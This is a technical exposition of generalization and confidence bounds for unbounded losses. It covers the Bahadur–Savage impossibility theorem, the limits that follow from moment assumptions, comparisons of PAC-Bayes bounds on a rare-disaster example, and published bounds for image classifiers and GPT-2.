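Every bound for unbounded losses so far has required the user to supply a constant, such as a second moment or a variance proxy. A better proof cannot remove this requirement, because a sample contains almost no information about outcomes too rare to appear in it. The argument for this also gives the smallest limit that any valid method could report under a given assumption.

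### A sample in which nothing went wrong

Suppose a predictor costs nothing on most inputs but causes a disaster of cost C with probability p, so that its risk is pC. With probability (1 − p)ⁿ the disaster stays out of the sample and all n losses are zero. Let u be the upper limit that some method reports for such a sample. If u is below pC, the method fails every time this happens. A method that may fail with probability at most δ therefore needs u ≥ pC for every p with (1 − p)ⁿ > δ, which gives

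u ≥ C(1 − δ^{1/n}) ≈ C·ln(1/δ)/n.

If all n = 10,000 observed losses are zero and δ = 0.05, no valid method can put the risk below 0.0003·C, where C is the loss from a disaster absent from the sample. This limit is 0.30 for a loss of 1,000 and 300 for a loss of a million. The factor 0.0003 follows the statisticians' rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on an event's probability at about 3/n after n trials without the event.

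Choosing the predictor on the same sample raises this floor. Take N hypotheses with a uniform prior and independent disasters of probability p. At least one of them has a clean record with probability 1 − (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)^N, which exceeds δ unless (1 − p)ⁿ is at most about δ/N. A posterior that puts all its weight on a clean hypothesis has a divergence of ln N. If a bound depends only on the divergence and on the posterior's own losses, it must therefore be at least about

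C(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n = CB/n.

At a divergence of 20 the floor is 0.0023·C, and the kl form gives 0.0028·C, so a better proof could gain little here.

If C has no ceiling, the only valid limit is infinite. For any finite u the method reports, we can choose p small enough that (1 − p)ⁿ > δ, and then a C above u/p makes the reported limit wrong.

### The theorem of Bahadur and Savage

The sample of zeros makes the calculation easy, but the same thing happens with any data. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that no useful confidence interval for a mean is valid for all distributions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a short proof for variables unbounded in both directions. The part of the proof about upper limits only requires losses to be unbounded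 above.

Suppose a method computes an upper limit on the mean loss from n draws, and the limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every loss distribution with a finite mean. Let F be any such distribution, with mean R, and let y be any number above R. Let F′ be the distribution that gives a loss of R + (y − R)/ε with small probability ε and otherwise draws from F. Its mean is y, so on data from F′ the limit must be at least y with probability at least 1 − δ. But with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, n draws from F′ contain no such added loss, and they are then distributed exactly like n draws from F. On data from F, the limit must therefore be at least y with probability at least 1 − δ − nε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small and y arbitrarily large, the limit is infinite with probability at least 1 − δ.

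At δ = 0.05, a valid method reports infinity for at least 95 per cent of samples, even if the true losses are well behaved. A method that ignores the data and reports infinity 95 per cent of the time and zero otherwise would do as well. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) sets out the original theorem, which also covers randomised methods and samples whose size depends on the data, so collecting more data until the result looks satisfactory does not help.

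Assuming finite moments doesn't help either. Romano and Wolf (2000) point out in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* that the theorem holds even if every distribution under consideration has finite moments of all orders. Adding one huge loss to such a distribution leaves all its moments finite. The user needs a known upper limit on a moment, and knowing that the moment is finite doesn't provide one. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016) attributes the difficulty to how closely distributions with one mean approximate distributions with any other. *On Local Inference for Functionals of Ill-Posed Inverse Problems* (2026) counts the theorem as the earliest of a family of such results, which now includes one for regression with errors in the explanatory variables.

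Applied statisticians often use the normal approximation or the bootstrap, which resamples the observed data. Neither requires a known bound on a moment. Both have the right coverage in the limit for each fixed distribution, but how large a sample they need depends on the distribution. Romano and Wolf illustrate the problem with a variable that is almost always zero. If a disaster has probability 1 in 100,000, then about 90 per cent of samples of 10,000 contain only zeros. Every bootstrap resample is then also all zeros, so the interval contains only 0, even though the true risk is 10 if the disaster causes a loss of a million.

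Romano and Wolf avoid the problem by assuming a known range. For variables in [0,1], they construct an interval that is valid at every sample size and whose width approaches that of the normal approximation. They call the extra width needed for full validity "negligible". This is consistent with the floor of C·ln(1/δ)/n, which shrinks faster than 1/√n and so adds little to the width when n is very large. At n = 10,000 and C = 1,000, the floor is still 0.30.

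PAC-Bayes bounds limit the average risk over all inputs, but a user may want to know the expected loss for one particular input. Knowing the range of the losses doesn't guarantee a narrow interval for this quantity. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the inputs are continuous and the losses lie in [0,C], an interval that is valid for every distribution has an average width of at least 2(1 − α)s²/C, where α is its failure probability and s² is a lower limit on the variance of the loss at each input. This minimum does not shrink as the sample grows. For example, if every input has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster with a loss of 1,000, and the loss is otherwise 0, the expected loss is 1 everywhere, but the average width of a 95 per cent interval stays above 1.89 for any amount of data.

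Lower limits on the average risk R are easier to obtain than upper limits. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) studies tests of a mean that assume only nonnegative observations, with unbounded support and possibly infinite variance. The simplest result of this kind follows from Markov's inequality. The average R̂ of n nonnegative losses exceeds R/δ with probability at most δ, so R is at least δR̂ with probability at least 1 − δ. Without further assumptions, data can therefore show that a predictor's risk is high, but low observed losses cannot show that its risk is low.

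### The floor under a moment assumption

A limit on a moment restores a finite floor, because it makes very costly disasters very improbable. With a second moment of at most M, a disaster of probability p can cost at most √(M/p), and its risk is then √(Mp). Setting p to 1 − δ^{1/n} as before gives

u ≥ √(M(1 − δ^{1/n})) ≈ √(M·ln(1/δ)/n).

For a single predictor fixed in advance, the one-sided bound for nonnegative losses has width √(2M·ln(1/δ)/n), so it is within a factor of about √2 of the smallest width any method could give for this sample.

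For other moments, let r be the order, which earlier sections called p, and M_r the limit on the expected r-th power of the loss. The costliest disaster of probability p now costs (M_r/p)^{1/r}, and the floor is

M_r^{1/r}(1 − δ^{1/n})^{(r−1)/r} ≈ M_r^{1/r}(ln(1/δ)/n)^{(r−1)/r}.

The table gives the floor and the loss from the disaster that produces it, with δ = 0.05 and the constant set to 1 in each row.

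| What the user knows | Cost of the worst disaster, n = 10,000 | Floor, n = 10,000 | Floor, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss exceeds 1 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.000003 |
| Fourth moment at most 1 | 7.6 | 0.0023 | 0.00007 |
| Second moment at most 1 | 58 | 0.017 | 0.0017 |
| Moment of order 1.5 at most 1 | 223 | 0.067 | 0.014 |
| Moment of order 1.1 at most 1 | 1,600 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Mean at most 1 | 3,300 | 1 | 1 |

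In the last row, a million clean observations do not improve the guarantee, because the floor equals what the user already knew. The earlier bounds for moments between 1 and 2 shrink at the same rate as the floor, so only their constants could improve. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (Wang and Ramdas, 2022) obtains this rate for two-sided intervals, up to logarithmic factors, and cites a matching lower bound from Devroye et al. (2016).

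### What a constant says about a loss of 1,000

A finite bound thus gets part of its strength from the assumption about the loss's tail. Take the probability that a loss is at least 1,000 above its mean. If the loss is sub-Gaussian with σ = 10, Chernoff's inequality limits this probability to exp(−1,000²/(2·10²)) = e^{−5000}. If the loss is sub-gamma with v = c = 10, the same inequality gives about e^{−96}, while a simpler formula often used for sub-gamma tails, exp(−x²/(2(v + cx))), gives e^{−50}. If we assume only that the variance is at most 10, Chebyshev's inequality gives 10^{−5}.

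| Assumption | Highest probability it allows | Constant that would allow 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian, σ = 10 | e^{−5000} | σ ≈ 208 |
| Sub-gamma, v = c = 10 | e^{−96} | c ≈ 86, with v = 10 |
| Variance at most 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Lower tail sub-Gaussian, σ = 10 | 1 in 10,000 | σ ≈ 3.2 |

The last row is there because an upper limit on the risk uses only the lower tail of the loss. An analyst who assumes the sub-Gaussian condition for that tail alone implicitly limits only the variance, to at most σ². The certificate therefore doesn't need the extreme claim in the first row. But even the weaker assumptions are strong. Nobody could verify a probability of 1 in 100,000 from 10,000 observations, and an analyst who assumes a variance of at most 10 does so before seeing any of them.

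If the second moment of the loss is at most 1, a disaster with loss C has probability at most 1/C². A sample of 10,000 with no such disaster limits the probability to 0.0003 at δ = 0.05. The sample therefore gives the smaller limit for losses below 58, and the assumption does for losses above 58. For a disaster with a loss of 1,000, the sample alone would allow a contribution of 0.30 to the risk, while the assumption allows only 0.001, so almost all of the reassurance about such a disaster comes from the second-moment limit the analyst assumed.

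### Why the sample cannot confirm the constant

No test on the same data can reliably detect that the constant M is too small if it also usually accepts a correct one. Take the earlier Pareto loss, with mean 0.5 and second moment 1, and add a disaster that has probability p = one in a million and causes a loss of one million. The risk rises from 0.5 to 1.5 and the second moment to about a million. A sample of n = 10,000 contains no disaster with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, about 99 per cent, and then has the same distribution as a sample from the original loss. Any test that accepts M = 1 for 95 per cent of samples from the original loss therefore also accepts it for at least 94 per cent of samples from the altered one, where M is too small by a factor of about a million.

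Chen derives the general statement from the 1956 theorem. A quantity is "uncontrollable" if no number computed from the data exceeds it with any fixed positive probability under every distribution. The variance, the highest possible value, and the difference between the mean and the median are all uncontrollable. Even ten times the sample variance is therefore not guaranteed to exceed the true variance with any fixed positive probability.

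Constants that don't depend on the scale of the loss are no easier to check. The earlier bound for squared error needed only the kurtosis of the residuals, which is 3 for a Gaussian. But an extreme residual that occurs with probability p can raise the kurtosis to nearly 1/p, which is a million in this example, and the sample usually won't contain such a residual.

Data can still cast doubt on a constant, as the earlier loss of 1,000 did on M = 1, and larger samples are more likely to include rare disasters. With three million observations, a disaster of probability one in a million appears at least once in 95 per cent of samples. But the same argument then applies to disasters ten times rarer, which can produce losses ten times as large and so contribute equally to the risk.

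A trustworthy constant has to come from outside the sample. Sometimes a contract caps liability, or the user can calculate the moment, as in the off-policy problem, where the agent knew both policies. The prior of a PAC-Bayes bound can't supply the constant, because it is a distribution over hypotheses and contains no information about how often disasters happen.

### Do robust estimators avoid the problem?

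Statisticians have solved part of the heavy-tail problem with better estimators of the mean. The width of the confidence interval around Catoni's estimator, for example, depends on δ only through ln(1/δ).

The improvement affects δ but not M. In *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails*, Holland sets the scale of the estimator from the true second moment and notes that in practice users will inevitably substitute an upper bound on it. Wang and Ramdas state that a known upper bound on some moment of order above 1 is necessary, and cite Bahadur and Savage as the reason. When they tested the method on simulated Pareto losses with infinite variance, they gave it an upper bound of 5 on the central moment of order 1.5. They also prove that 95 per cent intervals with equal error probabilities on both sides cannot reliably be narrower than about 3.9σ/√n for every distribution of variance σ², and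 this width goes to infinity with σ. *Can we have it all?* (2025), which constructs intervals for means and regression coefficients that are valid at every sample size, also relies on moment restrictions to avoid such impossibility results.

Some robust estimators can be computed without the constant. The median-of-means estimator splits the sample into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages, and the number of blocks depends only on δ. But to bound how far the estimate may be from the risk, the user must still supply a variance. In the example with the added disaster, an analyst who uses Catoni's estimator with M = 1 and δ = 0.05 reports a width of 0.024, while one who knows that the true second moment is about a million reports 24. In 99 per cent of cases, there is no way to tell from the sample which width is right.

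### What "non-vacuous" can mean without a ceiling

Without a ceiling on the loss, a bound needs a benchmark to count as non-vacuous, and there are at least three candidates.

The weakest test is whether the bound improves on the assumption alone. If the second moment is at most M, the risk is at most √M before any data arrive, because the square of a mean never exceeds the mean of the squares. With zero training loss and B = 23, the one-sided bound falls below √M as soon as n exceeds 2B = 46, so the test is easy to pass. With M equal to a million and n = 10,000, the bound is still as high as 68, but it passes because the assumption alone gives 1,000. The test is even easier to pass under a sub-Gaussian assumption, where any finite bound is enough because knowing σ puts no limit on the mean.

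To make a decision, a user can compare the bound with the loss from a safe default action, such as passing every case to a human expert. In the regression experiment of Haddouche and colleagues, the default was always predicting zero, and their bound is useful only if it is lower than that default's largest possible loss. If the default's loss is a per case, the floors above give the minimum number of loss-free observations the comparison needs. This is C·ln(1/δ)/a with a known ceiling C, or M·ln(1/δ)/a² with a known second moment M. For a = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, a ceiling of a million requires about 6 million loss-free observations. A second moment of a million requires about 12 million, and a second moment of 1 requires only about 12. The decision therefore depends far more on M than on the data. The comparison also assumes that the default has no unseen disasters of its own.

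The most demanding benchmark is accuracy, which requires the bound to be within a stated factor, say 2, of the true risk. Rare disasters make this impossible for most samples. If the whole risk comes from a disaster of probability p and the sample is clean, even an analyst who knows C exactly must report a bound at least ln(1/δ)/(np) times the true risk. For p equal to one in a million and n = 10,000, this factor is 300, whatever C is. A user also can't tell from an upper limit alone whether it meets the benchmark. That would require a lower limit above zero, and a clean sample is compatible with zero risk. Accuracy can be checked in simulations, where the experimenter knows the true risk.

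## The bounds compared on one rare and very costly outcome

The true risk is known in an invented example, so we can see how far above it each bound lies. Suppose a predictor makes an ordinary error, with a loss of 1, on 5 per cent of inputs. On one input in 100,000 it causes a disaster with a loss of C = 1,000, and otherwise its loss is zero. For simplicity, every hypothesis the analyst might choose has the same probabilities.

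With p = 10⁻⁵, disasters add pC = 0.01 to the risk and bring it to 0.06. They make up a sixth of the risk but 99.5 per cent of the second moment, M = 0.05 + pC² = 10.05. As in the running example, n = 10,000, the divergence is 20 and δ = 0.05, so B ≈ 23.0. A sample contains np = 0.1 disasters on average, and about 90 per cent of samples contain none. These clean samples have an empirical risk of about 0.05.

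The table gives the width each bound adds to the empirical risk of a clean sample. These widths are for a user who knows the smallest constant that holds in this example and has set λ, or the truncation cut-off, to its best value in advance.

| Bound | What the user had to know | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | Variance 10.05 | at least 3,120 |
| HYPE, best α | K(h) = 1,000 | 67.8 |
| Basic bound (Hoeffding) | C = 1,000 | 33.9 |
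| Sub-Gaussian, best constant | σ² ≈ 43,400 | 14.1 |
| kl form, losses divided by C | C = 1,000 | 3.03 |
| Bernstein, both tails | Variance 10.05 and C = 1,000 | 0.98 |
| Truncation, large losses set to zero | M = 10.05 | 0.47 |
| Truncation, min(ℓ,a) | M = 10.05 | 0.24 |
| Supermartingale of Haddouche and Guedj | M = 10.05 | 0.219 |
| One-sided second moment | M = 10.05 | 0.215 |
| Supermartingale of Chugg and colleagues | M = 10.05 | 0.176 |

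The truncation rows use the bound of Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues with γ = 2. This choice multiplies the training loss by 1.39, which adds another 0.019 to the bound. The chi-squared width is larger than the worst possible loss, because a KL divergence of 20 puts a factor of at least 485 million under the square root.

Every bound that uses only the range has a width of 3 or more, and every bound that uses only the second moment has a width below 0.5.

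### The best sub-Gaussian constant

For a loss that equals C with probability p and zero otherwise, the smallest valid variance proxy is

σ² = C²(1 − 2p)/(2 ln((1 − p)/p)).

Kearns and Saul published the underlying inequality in 1998. *On the Concentration of the Missing Mass* (2012) refined it and proved it rigorously. Schlemm gave a direct proof in *The Kearns–Saul inequality for Bernoulli and Poisson-binomial distributions* (2014). *On the sub-Gaussianity of the Beta and Dirichlet distributions* (2017) derives the same constant by a different method.

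No smaller constant works. Let L = ln((1 − p)/p) and t = 2L/C. Then 1 − p + p·exp(tC) simplifies to (1 − p)/p, so the centred cumulant generating function of the loss at this t is L(1 − 2p), which equals t²σ²/2.

In the example, L is about 11.5 and σ is about 208. The ordinary errors change σ² by only about 0.01 per cent. Hoeffding's lemma would give σ = 500, so the better constant makes the bound 2.4 times tighter. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) notes that the Kearns–Saul inequality improves on Hoeffding's unless the mean is exactly in the middle of the range. But σ² is still more than 4,000 times the variance. According to *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables* (2019), σ² can equal the variance of a two-valued variable only when p = 1/2.

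The constant σ² is so large because the sub-Gaussian condition must hold for every t, and the constant is determined at t = 0.023, on the upper-tail side. The bound itself uses a t of about 0.0003. *Convex-Order Comparison under Bernstein Moment Bounds* (2026) studies the condition when it must hold only for |t| up to some limit. A limit below 2L/C allows a smaller constant. For example, a limit of 0.0043 reduces σ² from 43,400 to about 72 and the width to 0.69.

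An upper limit on the risk needs a condition only on the loss's lower tail. For that tail, the reweighted distribution in the proof of Hoeffding's lemma gives the disaster a probability of at most p, so its variance is at most C²p(1 − p) ≈ 10. Using this one-sided constant reduces the width from 14.1 to 0.21, the same as the second-moment bound. Nearly all of the original width therefore comes from the condition on the upper tail.

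Bernstein's bound has the same problem in a milder form. Its width is √(2vB/n) + CB/(3n), where v is the variance. The second term contributes 0.77 of the 0.98 width and is needed only because of the upper tail.

### One disaster in the sample

About 9 per cent of samples contain exactly one disaster. The disaster raises the empirical risk from 0.05 to 0.15, although the true risk is still 0.06. The next table gives the full upper limits on the risk, with the same constants and tuning parameters as before.

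| Bound | No disaster in the sample | One disaster |
|---|---|---|
| kl form | 3.08 | 3.44 |
| Truncation, min(ℓ,a) | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| One-sided second moment | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Supermartingale of Chugg and colleagues | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| The same, with t chosen afterwards | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| Supermartingale of Haddouche and Guedj | 0.27 | 1.45 |

The second-moment limit rises by C/n = 0.1, the disaster's share of the average loss. In the bound of Haddouche and Guedj, each loss ℓ enters as ℓ + tℓ²/2. The best t for a clean sample is 0.0217, so a loss of 1,000 counts as about 11,800 and raises the bound by 11,800/n = 1.18.

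Part of this increase comes from fixing t in advance. The observed mean square and M add up to about 10 in a clean sample and 110 after one disaster, and the best t for 110 is less than a third of the best t for 10. That smaller t would have given a width of 0.72 instead of 1.30.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues proved a second-moment bound that makes this adjustment automatically. Write A for the posterior average of the observed mean square plus 2M(h) + 1. Provided that A·KL(Q‖P) ≤ n, the width is

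√((2A/(3n))(KL(Q‖P) + ln(ξ/δ))), with ξ = 2en(n + 1)² ln(en).

In the example, ln(ξ/δ) is 34.6 while ln(1/δ) is only 3.0, so the row with t chosen afterwards starts higher, at 0.33. With one disaster, its limit is 0.81, well below 1.45 but slightly above the 0.76 for the same process with t fixed in advance.

The supermartingale bound of Chugg and colleagues gives the lowest limit in the table for nine samples out of ten, but a much higher one for most of the rest. Its average limit over all samples is 0.28, almost the same as for the one-sided bound, so a user who wants only an upper limit gains little here from using the observed squares.

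### How the width compares with the disaster's contribution

When disasters dominate the second moment, M is about pC². The second-moment width is then √(2pC²B/n), and dividing it by the disaster's true contribution pC gives

√(2B/(np)).

The cost C cancels, so the ratio depends only on B and on np, the expected number of disasters in the sample. With np = 0.1 the ratio is 21, which means the bound allows for 21 times the harm that disasters cause.

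The width equals the disaster's contribution when the sample contains 2B = 46 disasters on average, which takes 4.6 million observations at p = 10⁻⁵. The width falls to half the contribution at 184 expected disasters and to a tenth at 4,600. A single rule fixed in advance has B ≈ 3.0, so the width equals the contribution at about 6 expected disasters.

When the analyst selects the posterior on the same sample, the smallest possible bound for a known second moment is about √(MB/n), which is 0.15 here. So a better proof could remove little more than the factor of 2 under the root.

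For the basic bound, the ratio of width to contribution is

C√(B/(2n))/(pC) = √(B/(2n))/p.

C cancels here too, but the ratio grows like 1/p instead of 1/√p. It is about 3,400 in the example, and HYPE's ratio is twice that. The best sub-Gaussian constant gives √(B/(n ln(1/p)))/p, about 1,400, which grows more slowly than 1/p only by the slowly changing factor √ln(1/p). If disasters become a hundred times rarer and C stays the same, the ratio for the basic bound increases a hundredfold and the ratio for the second-moment bound tenfold.

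The kl form behaves differently once disasters start to appear in the sample. Let k = KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ), which is 28.3 in the example. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues derive a slightly looser but explicit version of the kl form, whose width for losses up to C is

Ck/n + √(2CR̂(Q)k/n).

For a clean sample with few ordinary errors the first term dominates, and the ratio is about k/(np), which again grows like 1/p. But suppose disasters cause most of the risk and appear about as often as expected, so that R̂(Q) ≈ pC. The ratio is then

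k/(np) + √(2k/(np)).

When np is much larger than k, the square root dominates and nearly equals the ratio of the second-moment bound. A user who knows only C therefore does almost as well as one who knows M when the sample contains many disasters, and knowing M makes a large difference only when disasters are too rare to measure.

### What M already implies without data

Losses of C or more contribute at most M/C to the risk. With M = 10.05 and C = 1,000, this limit is about 0.01, which is the disaster's true contribution. Anyone who knows M can therefore bound that contribution tightly before collecting any data. The second-moment bound uses the same M and 10,000 observations, and allows 0.215.

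The largest disaster probability that M permits is M/C², so a disaster with loss C contributes at most M/C to the expected loss. The width √(2MB/n) is smaller than M/C only if this probability would produce more than 2B = 46 disasters in the sample on average. For C = 1,000 and n = 10,000, that requires M to be above 4,600. With a smaller M, the assumption alone limits the disaster's contribution more tightly than the bound does.

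The variance and σ² provide the same information, since each limits the probability of such a disaster to about one in 100,000. Only HYPE, the basic bound and the kl form use no information about p, and their widths are between 3 and 68.

A user who also knows that no loss lies between 1 and 1,000 can get a tighter limit than any bound in the first table gives. The user caps every loss at 1, applies the kl form to the capped losses, and adds M/C for the excess. With an empirical risk of 0.05, the kl form gives 0.068, and adding 0.010 gives a limit of 0.078, against a true risk of 0.06. The limit hardly changes if the sample contains a disaster. The 10,000 observations are used to estimate only the ordinary errors, and the 0.010 for disasters comes entirely from the assumption.

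Such a limit is only as reliable as the value of M. If the true p were 10⁻⁴, ten times what the user assumed, the risk would be 0.15, and the limit of 0.078 would be wrong. The second-moment limit of 0.265 would still be correct. For a clean sample, it remains correct until p reaches about 0.0002, or 21 times the assumed value, so the ratio √(2B/(np)) is also the factor by which p can exceed its assumed value before this limit fails.

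Constants that describe the tail more precisely make the bound tighter, but they also make the circularity worse. *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2023) defines a constant from the lower tail alone, for t in a finite interval, and observes that keeping the interval away from zero often reduces the constant. The reduction is large here. For t of 0.35 or more, a variance proxy of 0.10 is enough, and the width is only 0.024. But the user needs p and C to calculate this proxy, and pC accounts for 0.010 of the width. An analyst who estimated the proxy from a sample without the disaster would get 0.043, however large the loss from the disaster was.

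The same pattern holds for moments of lower order. Aminian's one-sided bound covers moments of order r between 1 and 2, and Eshima and colleagues recover it with the same constants. For a clean sample, it gives the following limits.

| Order r of the known moment | Its value | Limit from the moment alone | Limit with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.05 | 3.17 | 0.265 |
| 1.5 | 0.366 | 0.512 | 0.147 |
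| 1.1 | 0.070 | 0.089 | 0.114 |

The limits with data improve as r decreases because the moment approaches the risk. At r = 1.1, the user would do better to ignore the data. A user who knows only that M is at most 10.05 gains nothing by switching to r = 1.5, because the largest moment of order 1.5 compatible with this M is 5.6, which gives a width of 0.60.

### Which of these limits are informative?

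The weakest test for a non-vacuous bound is whether it is below the limit that the user's constants imply without data. The range alone limits the risk to 1,000, and M limits it to 3.17, so every bound that uses one of them passes. A known variance or σ doesn't limit the mean, so formally even the chi-squared bound of over 3,000 passes.

This benchmark becomes much harder to beat if the user also knows that ordinary errors have a loss of 1 and disasters a loss of 1,000. Together with M, this limits the risk to 1.01 before any data arrive. HYPE, the basic bound, the kl form, the sub-Gaussian bound and the chi-squared bound all give higher limits, and Bernstein's bound is slightly too high at 1.03.

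Suppose the user can instead choose a safe default that has a loss of 0.5 per case. For a clean sample, the second-moment bound, both supermartingale bounds with t fixed in advance, and truncation with min(ℓ,a) all show that the predictor is better than the default. Truncation that sets large losses to zero gives 0.54 at γ = 2, which is too high to show this, but 0.47 at γ = 1.2. After one disaster in the sample, both supermartingale bounds are above 0.5, while the second-moment and truncation bounds are still below it.

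A limit within a factor of 2 of the true risk must be at most 0.12. No bound in the first table comes close to this. The moment of order 1.1 gives 0.114 and the capped losses give 0.078, but in both cases the user's constant already included the figure for the disaster.

### Changing the cost, the probability and the sample size

The last table varies the example and shows how many disasters each sample contains. This is the expected number, or zero if fewer than one is expected. The supermartingale column uses Haddouche and Guedj's bound with the best t for each sample.

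| Change to the example | Disasters in sample | True contribution | Basic | kl form | Bernstein | Supermartingale | Second moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.01 | 33.9 | 3.03 | 0.98 | 0.219 | 0.215 |
| C = 1,000,000 | 0 | 10 | 33,900 | 2,830 | 981 | 218 | 214 |
| C = 100,000, p = 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 0.01 | 3,390 | 283 | 78.8 | 2.18 | 2.14 |
| p = 0.001 | 10 | 1 | 33.9 | 4.58 | 2.91 | 3.08 | 2.14 |
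| n = 1 million | 10 | 0.01 | 3.39 | 0.082 | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| n = 100 million | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.339 | 0.0065 | 0.0022 | 0.0031 | 0.0021 |

Raising C alone multiplies the disaster's contribution and every width by about 1,000, so the ranking stays the same. In the third row, the disaster is a hundred times rarer and its loss is a hundred times larger, so its contribution stays at 0.01. The second-moment bound's width grows tenfold, and the basic bound's width grows a hundredfold. The last row, where the sample contains a thousand disasters, is the only one in which any width is smaller than the contribution.

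Bernstein's bound becomes tighter than the supermartingale bound when the expected number of disasters in the sample exceeds about seven. Its scale term shrinks like 1/n, faster than the rest of its width. The supermartingale bound includes both the observed and the true second moment, so with many disasters it stays about 1.4 times as wide as the one-sided bound.

The kl form also improves quickly with n, but at 100 million observations it is still three times as wide as the second-moment bound. Its square-root term contains CR̂(Q) = 60 where the second-moment bound has M = 10. The difference is due to the ordinary errors, which cause most of the risk and which the kl form treats as if the same average loss had come from rare losses of size C.

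These comparisons assume the user knows M exactly. If the user knows only that M ≤ 2,000, which allows disasters with a probability of up to 0.002, the second-moment width rises to 3.03 and matches the kl form. With a larger upper limit on M, the kl form is tighter, and it requires the user to know only C.

The width also depends on the divergence. For a single rule fixed in advance, the width of the chi-squared bound falls from over 3,000 to 0.14, which is below Bernstein's 0.18 but above the one-sided second-moment bound's 0.08.

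## Bounds computed for real models, and how their losses were capped

In the invented example, we knew the loss a disaster would cause. Published bounds for real models use losses that are easier to measure, mostly log loss and error rates. A few leave the log loss unbounded and estimate its tail, but most use a loss with a maximum value. That maximum may be real, as when a contract limits liability, or it may replace the original question with an easier one.

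### Training image classifiers with an unbounded log loss

In *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds*, Xitong Zhang and co-authors trained neural networks by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound, without clipping the log loss first. Their tail condition involves t, the weight on each observation, and only has to hold for t between two positive numbers t₁ and t₂:

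E_{h∼P} E_Z[exp(t(R(h) − ℓ(h,Z)))] ≤ exp(t²K).

The constant K depends on the prior. For any t in the interval, the bound is

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + B/(tn) + tK.

The bound uses t₁ = 0.5 and t₂ = 10, so the divergence adds little to it. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a divergence of 10,000 adds at most 0.4. But these values also keep the tail term from falling below K/2, however many images there are.

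Zhang and colleagues note that for a nonnegative loss with a finite mean, a finite K always exists, because K can be the mean divided by t₁. But with this choice of K, the tail term for a single hypothesis is at least as large as the risk, so the bound is vacuous.

The theorem also has the same flaw as Germain and colleagues' regression bound: its condition averages over the prior for only one observation, so the theorem can fail. For example, suppose the prior is uniform on 485 million hypotheses, so that a posterior concentrated on one of them has a divergence of 20 from the prior. The loss is always 1 for 99 per cent of the hypotheses. The other 1 per cent have independent losses of 0 or 2 with equal probability. K = 0.048 satisfies the condition, and with n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and t = 0.5 the theorem allows a gap of 0.029 between risk and training loss. But among the 4.85 million hypotheses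 whose losses vary, the lowest training loss will be about 0.05 below the risk. Imposing the condition on every hypothesis separately makes the theorem valid and raises K to 0.48.

Nobody knows K for a neural network, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it before training. For each of several prior variances, they draw ten networks from the prior and compute their losses on the training images. They then find the smallest K that satisfies the condition for these networks and images, and interpolate K for the variances in between. Their theory accounts for choosing the prior variance from the data, but it assumes K is known and does not bound the error in the estimate.

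Ten networks are a small sample for estimating an exponential average, because a small part of the prior can dominate it. Ten draws have a 60 per cent chance of missing a region that holds 5 per cent of the prior's weight. The estimate also uses each network's average training loss in place of its unknown risk, so it is too low if the training images lack a rare outcome with a high loss, as in the invented example.

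Zhang and colleagues compared their method with two other bounds for unbounded losses, using the same training procedure, and with four methods for bounded losses. They used convolutional networks with 9, 13 and 15 layers.

| Training method | Value of the bound, 9 layers | Test accuracy, 9 layers | 13 layers | 15 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian bound | 5.17 | 78.5% | 84.3% | 85.0% |
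| One-sided tail bound, t from 0 | 5.08 | 78.4% | 84.4% | 85.1% |
| Best of four bounded-loss methods | not given | 83.5% | 85.4% | 86.0% |
| New bound | not given | 85.5% | 88.3% | 87.6% |

The values 5.17 and 5.08 hardly fell during training. Both are far above 2.30, the test loss of both the untrained network and uniform guessing among ten classes. The sub-Gaussian constant may be too small, because Zhang and colleagues had to restrict t to between −1 and 1 to compute it.

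Their tables give no values for the new bound, so they show that it is a good training objective but not that it provides a useful guarantee. The reported accuracies are for the network at the posterior mean, after an optional second stage that lowers the training loss without using the bound. Skipping that stage reduced accuracy by about 10 per cent for two larger networks.

### Smoothing a language model's predictions

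A language model gives a probability to each of the V tokens (words or pieces of words) that might come next, and its log loss on the actual next token has no maximum. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, saw no reason to assume that this loss has a sub-Gaussian or other familiar tail. They also considered bounding it with a range K(h) that depends on the hypothesis, but K(h) grows exponentially with the number of layers and is far too large to be useful.

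They changed the model instead. The smoothed model mixes the original prediction with a uniform distribution:

p_smooth = (1 − α)·p + α/V.

No token now has a probability below α/V, so the loss is at most log₂(V/α). For V = 50,000 and α = 0.01, this maximum is 22.25 bits. Smoothing raises the loss on any token by at most −log₂(1 − α), which is 0.0145 bits. Because the maximum depends on the logarithm of α, making α ten times smaller raises it by only 3.3 bits. When the loss is measured in money instead, a disaster that costs ten times as much raises C tenfold.

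Lotfi and colleagues treated whole documents as independent samples and applied a bound for losses with a fixed range to each document's average loss. They trained heavily compressed versions of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on the web-text collection OpenWebText. They counted a bound as non-vacuous if it was below 15.62 bits per token, the loss from uniform guessing.

| Version of GPT-2 | Bound, bits per token | Validation loss, bits per token |
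|---|---|---|
| Low-rank updates in a random subspace | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Low-rank updates only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
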